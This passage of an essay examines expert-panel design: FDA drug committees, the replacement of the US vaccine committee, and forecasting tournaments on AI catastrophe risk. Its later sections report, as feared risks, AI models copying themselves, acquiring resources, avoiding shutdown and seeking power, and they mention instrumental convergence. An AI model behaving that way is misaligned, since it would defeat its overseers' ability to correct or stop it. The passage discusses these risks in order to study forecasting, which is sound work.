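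Some committees leaned strongly towards approval or rejection. The cardiovascular committee was very good at rejecting bad products but poor at approving good ones, while the antimicrobials committee had the opposite pattern. Canen and Iaryczower attribute both committees' weak overall performance mainly to members' preferences rather than to poor information. A wider mix of preferences might have moderated either committee. But these results depend on the model, because nobody directly observes which recommendations were correct. The model assumes that members learn only from what presenters say in public, so it leaves out facts that only one member knows. Such facts were the main reason disagreement helped in the hidden-profile experiments.

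### Beliefs and financial interests

In February 2005, two FDA committees met jointly to consider painkillers that could cause heart problems. They voted 17–13, with two abstentions, to keep Pfizer's Bextra on the market, and 17–15 to let Merck resume selling Vioxx, which it had withdrawn. The New York Times reported that ten of the 32 voters had financial ties to drug companies. Those ten had voted 9–1 in favor of each drug. Without their votes, the committees would have opposed Bextra 12–8 and Vioxx 14–8.

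The Vioxx result was also fragile because four of the 17 votes in favor came with conditions, such as a lower dose or use only in children. Urfalino and Costa point out that without these votes, 13 members supported the drug and 15 opposed it.

Such reversals seem to have been rare. In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006), Peter Lurie and colleagues studied meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found that excluding members with conflicts would usually have made the margin less favorable to the drug, but would not have changed the majority's position at any meeting. They found only a weak relationship between some kinds of conflict and voting. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes their estimate that each additional person with a conflict made a meeting 10% more likely to favor the drug.

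Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over fifteen years. Members with financial ties only to the sponsor tended to vote in its favor, but members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not. Payments from competitors may offset payments from the sponsor, or the people whom several companies hire may be leading experts who do not depend on any one of them.

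Cooper and Golec found in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* that members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval by the FDA's narrow measure of conflict, but less likely to by a broader measure. Members' expertise had a stronger influence than their conflicts. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* found that committees whose members declared larger interests had broader discussions, perhaps because the FDA allows people with such interests to serve only when they know something that others do not.

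Having members with different interests is no substitute for having members with different beliefs, because a member's shares in the sponsor are not evidence about whether the drug works. Adding a member with shares in a rival company might balance the votes, but it would add evidence only if that person also had useful knowledge. If an AI panel had one adviser from each of five competing AI companies, all five might still believe that the industry's products are safe, or have an interest in avoiding regulation.

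The FDA has also worried about what members already believe, and wants them to arrive undecided. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* discusses "intellectual bias", the concern that a member is already too convinced of something, separately from financial conflicts. Seeking undecided members is reasonable for a new drug that few people have studied, but a panel on AI catastrophe that excluded everyone with a settled view would lose many of the best-informed people at both ends of the debate.

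Following the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, Urfalino and Costa distinguish financial pressures that secret ballots would relieve from those they would not. A doctor who hopes for future work from a company could vote against its drug in secret without fear of losing the work. A shareholder gains from approval whether or not anyone knows how they voted, so secrecy would not help. Public votes at least let outsiders compare members' votes with their financial ties, as The New York Times did in 2005.

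### Overruling a near-unanimous panel

Canen and Iaryczower report that the FDA fully follows its committees' recommendations 84% of the time and partly follows them another 10%. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* reports that the agency follows 97% of unanimous recommendations, compared with 82% of majority ones. If the agency treats unanimity as a sign of confidence, herding may have given some recommendations more weight than they deserved.

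The FDA goes against its committees more often when they oppose a drug than when they support one. Between 2010 and 2021 it approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported and about a third of those they opposed. The best-known drug approved against a committee's advice is aducanumab, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease.

Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because the drug seemed unlikely to work. A later analysis found that patients on a high dose declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the favorable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes, even though the agency's presentation had been largely favorable.

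The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 through accelerated approval, which requires only that a measurable effect be reasonably likely to predict a benefit for patients. In this case, the effect was that the drug cleared deposits of the protein amyloid from the brain. The committee had not voted on whether this effect was enough for approval. Three of its members resigned in protest.

Part of this disagreement was about the evidence, but part was probably about how much evidence approval should require. Patients had few other options, so an official who feared withholding a useful drug could accept weaker evidence than the committee did. The agency could approve the drug despite the committee's near-unanimous opposition because the committee's vote was only advisory. Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, later restricted coverage mainly to patients in trials, and in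 2024 Biogen abandoned the drug and the trial meant to confirm its benefit. Other drugs that clear amyloid have since slowed decline modestly, which gives the agency's reasoning some support but doesn't show that aducanumab worked.

### Fewer votes and invited panels

The FDA now consults its committees less often, with 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Some of its leaders have also wanted fewer votes. Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?* reports that Robert Califf, commissioner under President Joe Biden, proposed moving away from what he called "gladiator votes" and towards discussion. It argues that an opioid meeting without a vote showed the limits of this approach. In 2024, other agency officials defended votes because they make a committee's position clear (Eglovitch, *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes*, 2024). Citeline's *Advisory Committees*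 found that public-interest and industry representatives both wanted to keep votes.

A panel can vote on a scale instead of voting yes or no, or not voting at all. In 1992, a member of an Institute of Medicine committee proposed that FDA advisers do this, for example from one to nine, to show how strongly they held their views. The committee was intrigued but thought the idea too novel. An AI panel could do something similar by publishing each member's probability estimate.

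In 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, said he wanted to stop convening committees to vote on individual drugs because he did not think they were needed. The agency's new commissioner, Marty Makary, had begun holding "expert panels". The agency invited each panel's members for a single discussion, without a vote. The FDA does not treat these panels as advisory committees, which must by law have balanced membership.

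In July 2025, an FDA panel discussed the use of SSRI antidepressants during pregnancy. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists called the panel "alarmingly unbalanced", saying that only one of its ten experts had spoken about the importance of these drugs for pregnant patients. A spokesman for the health department, which oversees the FDA, replied that calling the panel one-sided insulted the independent scientists and clinicians who took part.

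That reply defends the panelists' independence but does not answer the complaint about balance. Ten people can be honest, independent of one another and free of financial ties, and still agree because someone invited them for views they had already published. Their agreement is then better evidence about how they were chosen than about the drug. Balance would require enough knowledgeable people on each serious side to test the others' claims. It would not require five supporters and five critics, which could be false balance if most specialists take one side.

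A one-sided panel can be right. Another panel that month, on hormone treatment for menopause, was made up largely of the treatment's supporters. In November 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove prominent warnings from many of these products, and the college that had criticized the SSRI panel welcomed the change. Makary said he had not convened a formal committee because such meetings were bureaucratic, long, expensive and often conflicted. A formal committee might well have reached the same conclusion, but the agency would not have chosen its members for that one question, and their votes would have been on record.

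## The vaccine committee whose members were all replaced

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups of outsiders who advise US federal agencies, including the FDA's drug committees. It requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions. It also requires agencies to guard against inappropriate influence by whoever appoints the members. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed everyone on the national vaccine committee and chose their successors. Medical societies sued, and a federal judge had to decide what fair balance means.

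### What fair balance requires

The act does not list the points of view that count or give a formula for balancing them. In 1989 consumer groups complained in court that a food safety committee had no consumer representative, and they lost. Of the three appeals judges, one thought the committee was balanced enough, one thought courts had no standard for judging balance, and the third sided with the consumer groups.

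Later courts have been more willing to hear such cases. Judge Brian Murphy reviewed their decisions in his March 2026 vaccine committee order, which the government's lawyers attached to their appeal (Woodward and Zorn, 2026, *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*). People with a direct interest in a committee's work can sue, because Congress wanted affected groups to have some representation. In 2020 the appeals court for Murphy's region held that agencies can balance a committee in many different ways, and that a court should ask whether the balance is fair given the committee's job. That case concerned a written directive that barred a class of scientists from serving. A series of individual appointments is harder to challenge, because there may be no written policy to strike down.

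Agencies have largely taken points of view to mean professional backgrounds. The vaccine committee's balance plan calls for a mix of specialties and perspectives, such as pediatrics, nursing, consumer issues and state health departments, and for expertise in vaccines or public health. A committee could meet those requirements even if all its members gave the same estimate of a vaccine's risks.

### The dismissals and the new members

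Since 1964, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has recommended who should get which vaccines. The director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) can adopt or reject its advice. Once the director adopts a recommendation, insurers must cover the vaccine at no cost to the patient, so the committee has more influence than most advisory panels.

Kennedy, who had led a group that campaigns against vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the committee on June 9, 2025. He wrote in The Wall Street Journal that the committee was rife with conflicts of interest and had become a rubber stamp that never recommended against any vaccine. His department added that, without the dismissals, the Trump administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028. Two days later he named eight new members.

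Choosing members had previously taken about two years. Applicants submitted letters of recommendation and conflict-of-interest forms, and a steering committee reviewed them. Murphy estimated that Kennedy's process took less than four months, even if it began as soon as he took office in February.

By March 2026 the committee had fifteen members. Murphy found that nine of them appeared to lack the expertise its charter required. He saw no evidence that six of the nine, including a transplant surgeon, a psychiatrist and a pediatric cardiologist, had any relevant experience with vaccines. The other three had some arguably relevant experience. Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management, had two papers on vaccines, both from 2025, and Robert Malone had worked on early mRNA technology more than thirty years before. Murphy accepted that many members were distinguished in their own fields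 and that fuller evidence might show more expertise, but the government had offered only the short biographies on the committee's website.

The table shows the new committee's most disputed votes.

| Meeting | Proposal | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Stop using flu vaccines that contain the preservative thimerosal | Passed 5–1, with one abstention |
| September 2025 | Replace routine COVID-19 vaccination with individual decisions | Passed 12–0 |
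| September 2025 | Urge states to require a prescription for COVID-19 vaccines | Failed on a 6–6 tie |
| December 2025 | Replace routine hepatitis B vaccination with individual decisions for babies whose mothers test negative | Passed 8–3 |

The medical societies allege that members and invited speakers made inaccurate or misleading claims before the votes the societies challenged. At the June meeting, a former leader of Kennedy's old group presented the case against thimerosal, and an early version of her slides cited a study that does not exist. The CDC posted a staff review that found no link between thimerosal and autism, then took it down. Kennedy also called the medical societies special interest groups and removed their representatives from the working groups that examine studies before the full committee votes, so members heard less from the people most likely to object.

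Some of the biggest changes did not go through the committee. In May 2025, before the dismissals, Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. In January 2026, the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from seventeen to eleven without involving the members he had chosen.

### The court order and its aftermath

On March 16, 2026, Murphy ruled that the new membership probably broke the law. The societies had argued that most members shared Kennedy's opposition to vaccines, but Murphy based the ruling on the members' expertise and on how Kennedy had appointed them. Murphy reasoned that people who are not experts in vaccines cannot represent the range of views among vaccine experts. This makes the requirement easier to enforce, because a judge can check members' qualifications far more easily than their beliefs. But the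 ruling did not settle whether fifteen well-qualified people who all agreed with Kennedy would have been fairly balanced.

Murphy suspended thirteen appointments, the committee's votes and the January schedule until the case is decided. The government had asked him to suspend only enough appointments to restore balance. He refused because that would have meant choosing a committee himself, by veto. He also declined to ban meetings outright, but the committee could not meet anyway with only two members left.

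The government appealed only the suspension of the appointments. Woodward and Zorn argue that an appointment to an advisory committee has no legal effect of its own, because nothing changes until the CDC director adopts the committee's advice. On that view, the societies could challenge advice the director had adopted, but not the choice of advisers. The two lawyers also warn that the order could lead judges to check the credentials of advisers across the government. At a hearing on October 6, the appeals court's chief judge said it was hard to know "precisely what harm this relief was designed to address" (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*).

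By then the committee had canceled two meetings. In November, *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (IDSA Reporter, 2026), published by one of the societies that sued, reported that recommendations on measles and seasonal respiratory vaccines were still pending. In June the health department had given the committee a new charter that narrowed its role in recommending vaccines, and the department was taking nominations for new members until the end of December.

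Medical societies and states have tried to fill the gap with their own recommendations. The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes a schedule covering 18 diseases, which more than a dozen national medical societies have endorsed, according to YubaNet. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint recommendations. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called the societies' work a "Band-Aid" because they lack the resources to replace the federal committee. These rival advisers offer the public a wider range of views, but they do not have to meet and respond to one another's evidence.

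### Was the old committee closed to criticism?

Kennedy's supporters see the old committee as a closed group of people who thought alike. Its recruiting gives this view some support. Anyone could apply online, but the committee also sought candidates by emailing 30 partner organizations, its own current and past members, and contacts in vaccine research. People tend to recommend those they agree with, so this method could easily have passed over qualified critics.

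His specific charges are weaker. The committee did sometimes decide against vaccines. In 1999 it withdrew its recommendation of the first rotavirus vaccine after reports of bowel obstruction in infants, and in 2016 it advised against a nasal flu vaccine that had worked poorly. It also considered only vaccines that the FDA had already licensed or was about to license, so it would be expected to approve most of them. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found that the share of members reporting a conflict of interest fell from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024.

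The committee also did not simply approve what the government wanted, and its members did not always agree with one another. In September 2021 they voted 9–6 against COVID-19 boosters for people in high-risk jobs, and Rochelle Walensky, then the CDC's director, overruled them.

Kennedy's critics say he replaced one uniform committee with another that knew less. Murphy's findings support the claim that the new members knew less, but those members were not entirely uniform. They split evenly over prescriptions, three opposed the change on hepatitis B, and in June they renewed the annual flu vaccine recommendations. They may have differed from their predecessors in preferences as well as beliefs. Someone could favor individual decisions on hepatitis B because they think the vaccine does little for a baby whose mother tests negative, or because they value parents' choice more than high vaccination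 rates. The Federalist's *Judge Rules Parents Have Less Say In Pediatric Vaccine Schedule* (2026) defends Kennedy's changes largely on the grounds of parents' choice.

The critics have the better case overall. Even if the old committee was too uniform, Kennedy did not need to dismiss everyone to fix that. The committee had room for nineteen members, so he could have added two qualified dissenters to the existing seventeen. In the hidden-profile experiments, a single dissenter was often enough to make a group examine its evidence properly.

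### False balance and packing

People often treat the case as a warning against choosing members for their views at all. One danger is false balance, which means giving a poorly supported view the same standing as a well-supported one for the sake of variety. Suppose 95 out of 100 specialists put the chance that a vaccine causes some serious harm at 1%, and the other five put it at 50%. A panel that reflects the whole profession would average about 3.5%, while a panel with equal numbers from each side would average 25.5% without any new evidence about the vaccine. If the panel acts when its average reaches 10%, seating the two sides equally determines whether it acts. By the error identity, the evenly split panel has the lower expected error only if the true probability is above about 14%.

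The objection is weaker for AI catastrophe, because specialists disagree widely and there is no long record of outcomes to show who is right. A panel that included people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could accurately reflect expert opinion. It would still be false balance to reserve a seat for someone who holds a view that tests have already refuted, such as that no AI model can help find security flaws in software.

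The other danger is packing, which means choosing members who will reach the conclusion the appointer wants. Wide disagreement among experts makes this easier. Suppose 200 qualified specialists have estimates of some AI risk spread evenly from 0% to 40%. Fifteen picked at random would average about 20%, but an appointer could get an average of about 38.5% by picking the fifteen most worried, or about 1.5% by picking the fifteen least worried. Every member of all three groups would pass Murphy's test of expertise. If specialists mostly agreed, the appointer would have to go outside the field to skew the average that far, and outsiders would notice, as they did with the vaccine committee.

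Choosing members on credentials alone keeps out people who know too little, but it does not stop a biased appointer from favoring one side. Even an honest appointer may end up with a uniform panel if the usual credentials come from a few laboratories or departments. An appointer could instead set a minimum standard of expertise and then choose people with a range of beliefs from those who meet it. Publishing the members' estimates beside a survey of the whole field would let outsiders see whether the panel's views were typical of the field, skewed to one side or deliberately varied.

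### Who can remove the members

Staggered terms are meant to stop one appointer from replacing a body all at once. If a panel has sixteen members with four-year terms and four terms end each year, a new appointer gains a majority only in the third year. The vaccine committee had overlapping terms, but they did not protect it because Kennedy could dismiss members at any time. They may have given him a reason to do so, since his department complained about having to wait until 2028 to appoint a majority.

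Staggered terms therefore need a rule that members can be removed only for cause, such as misconduct or neglect of duty. Governors of the Federal Reserve have this protection. President Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook in August 2025, citing allegations of mortgage fraud that she denies, but she was still voting in October 2026. An appointer can always allege a cause, so the rule protects members only as far as courts are willing to examine the allegation.

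A general promise of independence does not always protect a panel's members from removal. By statute, the members of another US health panel, the Preventive Services Task Force, must be independent and, as far as practicable, free of political pressure. But the Supreme Court held in 2025 that the health secretary can remove them at will. Because some of the task force's recommendations bind insurers, the court treated its members as government officers who must answer to a superior. An AI panel with the power to delay a product might face the same problem in the United States.

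Independent nomination helps only if the appointer has to choose from the nominees. Under the old process, a steering committee recommended candidates for the vaccine committee, but Kennedy could ignore the process. Nominators can also favor people like themselves, so it would be safer to give several organizations with different outlooks a few nominations each. The government can rewrite rules that exist only in its own regulations. In December 2025, while the lawsuit was under way, it dropped the regulation requiring agencies to write membership balance plans.

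All of these protections would slow down a secretary trying to repair a packed committee as much as one trying to pack a good committee. Fixed, staggered terms are a reasonable compromise because they let a new government change a panel's membership gradually, while some of the people who disagree with it are still there to argue. Making the terms non-renewable would also remove the temptation to vote with reappointment in mind, which the Bank of England's record suggests is real.

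## Forecasters and experts who disagree about AI catastrophe

Anyone appointing a panel to cover the range of informed opinion on AI catastrophe needs to know how wide that range is. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers it effectively zero. Field (2025) cites both in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* to show how far apart prominent researchers are.

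Several safety researchers have recently expressed strong concern about AI catastrophe. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The same month, Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Hubinger's figure and suggests that people make up such numbers because the question has too many parts to keep in mind.

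People who announce an estimate may not be typical, so surveys are a better guide. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who did unusually well in earlier contests on short-run political and economic questions. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines an AI catastrophe as the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), also from the institute, reports the experts' estimate as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, and contrasts it with a 25% estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

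In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 surveyed experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are. That is over thirty times LEAP's figure for the same date. But MIT counts a million deaths or $100 billion in damage as a catastrophe, while LEAP's threshold is a tenth of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, so both groups could be right. Members of an oversight body who seem to disagree this widely may just be using different definitions.

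Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This preference does not indicate how likely they think a catastrophe is, because someone who puts the risk at 1% could hold it as easily as someone who puts it at 50%.

### The tournament of 2022

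From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see whether experts and superforecasters could change each other's minds. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other threats, such as nuclear war and pandemics. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the method in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. The organizers then combined the teams so that each included both groups. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts.

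Participants could earn prizes for explanations that their teammates voted most useful. For short-run questions, the institute also set aside money to reward accuracy once the answers were known. Questions about 2100 will be answered too late for that, so on long-run questions participants gave their own estimates and were paid for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. In an earlier trial on short-run questions, people who had to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy. A panel should still be wary of the method, because it rewards knowing what colleagues think. Superforecasters did better than experts at it only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters.

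The table shows the final median estimates for AI that Rose Hadshar and the institute reported. Extinction includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
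| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only eight times for 2100, so the groups disagreed partly about when the danger would come. They agreed about natural events such as asteroid impacts, giving them about a 0.004% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100. Both groups can use the record of past impacts to estimate that risk, but there is no comparable record for AI.

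Four months of discussion changed the groups' views very little. At the start, the median AI expert privately put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By the end, these figures had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still eight times as high, down from twelve. Even that change is hard to interpret because 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger thinks those who left would not have changed their minds much either.

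Poor discussion may be one reason. Karger recalls some excellent exchanges and others like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one typical argument, an expert relied on the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. Participants who commented on the announcement blamed slow written threads and having a dozen mostly anonymous teammates.

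*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants kept disagreeing because they looked for evidence that confirmed their views, on questions so distant that they would never be shown to be wrong. If they had simply been weighing evidence, their views should have converged. The paper reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. This fits the explanation, but those participants may simply expect the danger to arrive late.

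The experts were volunteers, not a representative sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a leading threat. A panel that recruited its AI experts through similar networks would probably get similar estimates.

Some of these estimates may reflect the wording of the question more than any belief about AI. In a separate survey, the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the estimates of the two groups in the tournament. The researchers then showed the same people the true chances of several rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. When the researchers took the rarest events off the list, several people picked the lowest number left. Nobody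 has run this test on experts or superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities. Still, a panel that asks its members for estimates should choose the format carefully and use the same one for everybody.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and a narrower subject. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical of the danger. All the worried participants were experts on the subject, while nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, forecast and argued, online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

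The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end among skeptics, and fell from 25% to 20% among worried participants. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the skeptics' arguments.

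The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an independent group that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Both sides agreed that this would be alarming. The skeptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

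Even a good crux settles little of the disagreement. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1%, would raise it to 1% after a positive finding, and gives that finding a 1% chance should lower the estimate only to about 0.09% if the finding never comes. The skeptics expected to learn almost nothing from the test because they were nearly sure how it would turn out. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers calculated that this crux would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, a reduction of about 5%.

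Most of the other cruxes mattered mainly to one group. The worried group cared more about progress in making AI follow human intentions, while the skeptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power. So if a panel commissioned research to settle one group's doubts, the results might not change the other group's views. Commonly debated topics, such as AI's near-term effects on the economy, hardly mattered to either group.

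The groups agreed about more than their headline numbers suggest. Both expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with skeptics giving this a 90% chance and worried participants 88%. The researchers also asked about bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery. Skeptics put the chance of such an outcome at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450.

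These dates reflected different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that when humans arrived somewhere new, they often wiped out less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents. Neither starting point is a fact about AI that either group could have looked up.

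### Who foresaw AI's progress

The tournament's short-run questions are one way to check which group to trust. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and that superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| AI result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
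|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results are far from independent, because they all reflect one trend that ran faster than expected. Multiplying the ratios of the two columns, which would favor the experts by about 65 to 1, therefore overstates the evidence. The fair weight is perhaps closer to that of a single result, between 2 and 4 to 1.

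The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists may expect fast progress in whatever they study, which happened to be right for AI. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and most individuals did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change.

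Accuracy on these questions also had no clear relation to views on long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction risk from AI than the least accurate quarter. People appointing members of an oversight body therefore can't yet use short-run scores to decide whose estimate of catastrophe to believe. The next large batch of questions will have answers in 2030.

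More recent forecasts had the same fault. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and experts less. Leaders of AI companies came closest, perhaps because they see unreleased models, although they were slightly too optimistic and have a financial interest in sounding optimistic. As with the drug committees, excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would also have excluded useful knowledge.

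Superforecasters have since caught up with experts in how much they expect from AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a LEAP survey from April and May 2026. Both groups gave higher answers than nine months before when asked to rate, on a ten-level scale, how much AI would matter by 2040, and the superforecasters' answers rose about twice as much. The superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as affordable AI that beats most professionals at nearly all desk work, was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. Both groups also forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, with medians of about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could complete tasks of just over three hours.

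Some people expect much faster progress. "AI 2027", a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI overtaking the best human AI researchers during 2027. The LEAP question uses a different test, counting AGI only once most panelists agree that it exists, but that hardly explains a twenty-year difference. The panel's record of underestimating progress is a reason to take the shorter timelines seriously, but it does not show that they are right.

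Superforecasters and experts would still disagree about catastrophe even if they agreed about AI progress. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters raised their estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, but the gap between them grew from under two percentage points to five.

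### Arguments that experts have not met

Some experts may dismiss the danger because they have never come across the arguments for it. Field asked 111 people, mostly academics who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, how well they knew certain ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the name. For scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people, the figures were 23% and 58%.

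Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field describes one camp that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an agent that might escape control. The camps overlap, though. Since 43% of respondents thought that people overstate catastrophic risks and 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have thought both.

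Field suggests that much skepticism about AI catastrophe comes from unfamiliarity, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The correlation may also arise because worried people read more about safety. And about one respondent in ten was a safety researcher, mostly from the fellowship program that funded the survey. Such researchers know the ideas and worry about the risks, so a few of them could produce much of the correlation.

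Field also ran a small experiment to test whether reading warnings about advanced technology changes people's opinions. Respondents were randomly assigned one of four texts, three with such warnings and one magazine article that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. Five minutes of reading is a weak treatment, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey, so longer study might still change minds. Both sides also had gaps in their knowledge, as the most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

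### What a mixed panel could pool

Nobody has fully broken down the disagreement by cause, but the studies put rough limits on how much some causes can explain. In the 2023 collaboration, the gap between the two sides' medians shrank by about a fifth. Some of that came from the news, so the information the two sides exchanged probably explains less than that. Unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain much of their gap either, because each side could summarize the other's case well. It may matter more among ordinary AI researchers, many of whom have never heard the arguments. Most of the remaining gap in the collaboration came from different expectations about the distant future and different rules for judging an argument, which is roughly what people mean by worldview.

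Putting worried experts and skeptical superforecasters in one body probably won't make them agree on the chance of extinction by 2100. Their disagreement is quite unlike a hidden profile, in which members each hold some of the facts needed to prove an answer.

A mixed panel could still produce better short-run forecasts. On the tournament's resolved questions, the participants' median forecast was far more accurate than a typical individual's. A panel might forecast whether a model will pass a test for a dangerous capability within a year, then check who was right. On such questions, mixing forecasters with experts hedges against either group being wrong. In 2022, it would have made the experts' AI forecasts slightly worse and their hydrogen price forecasts slightly better. A mixed panel could also agree in advance on which results would alarm the skeptics and which would reassure the worried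 members, as the participants did with METR's test. Members would then find it much harder to explain away a result they had said would change their minds.

### Averaging 0.1% with 20%

Suppose a panel has eleven members who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and eleven who put it at 20%. Their average is about 10%. The geometric mean, which averages ratios instead of differences, is 1.4%. Adding one more skeptic would make the median 0.1%, while adding one more worried member would make it 20%. If the panel acts when the combined estimate reaches 5%, its decision depends on which formula it uses, and nothing in the evidence about AI favors one formula over another.

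Two reasonable arguments support the figure of 10%. By the error identity, its squared error is always lower than the members' average squared error. Someone who thought each camp equally likely to be right should also bet as if the chance were 10%. But the second argument depends on a judgment about the camps, and here the equal weights come only from the number of members in each. With twelve skeptics and three worried members, the average would be 4%. Members of the same camp also don't form their views independently. In the collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, so the panel may have closer to two independent opinions than twenty-two.

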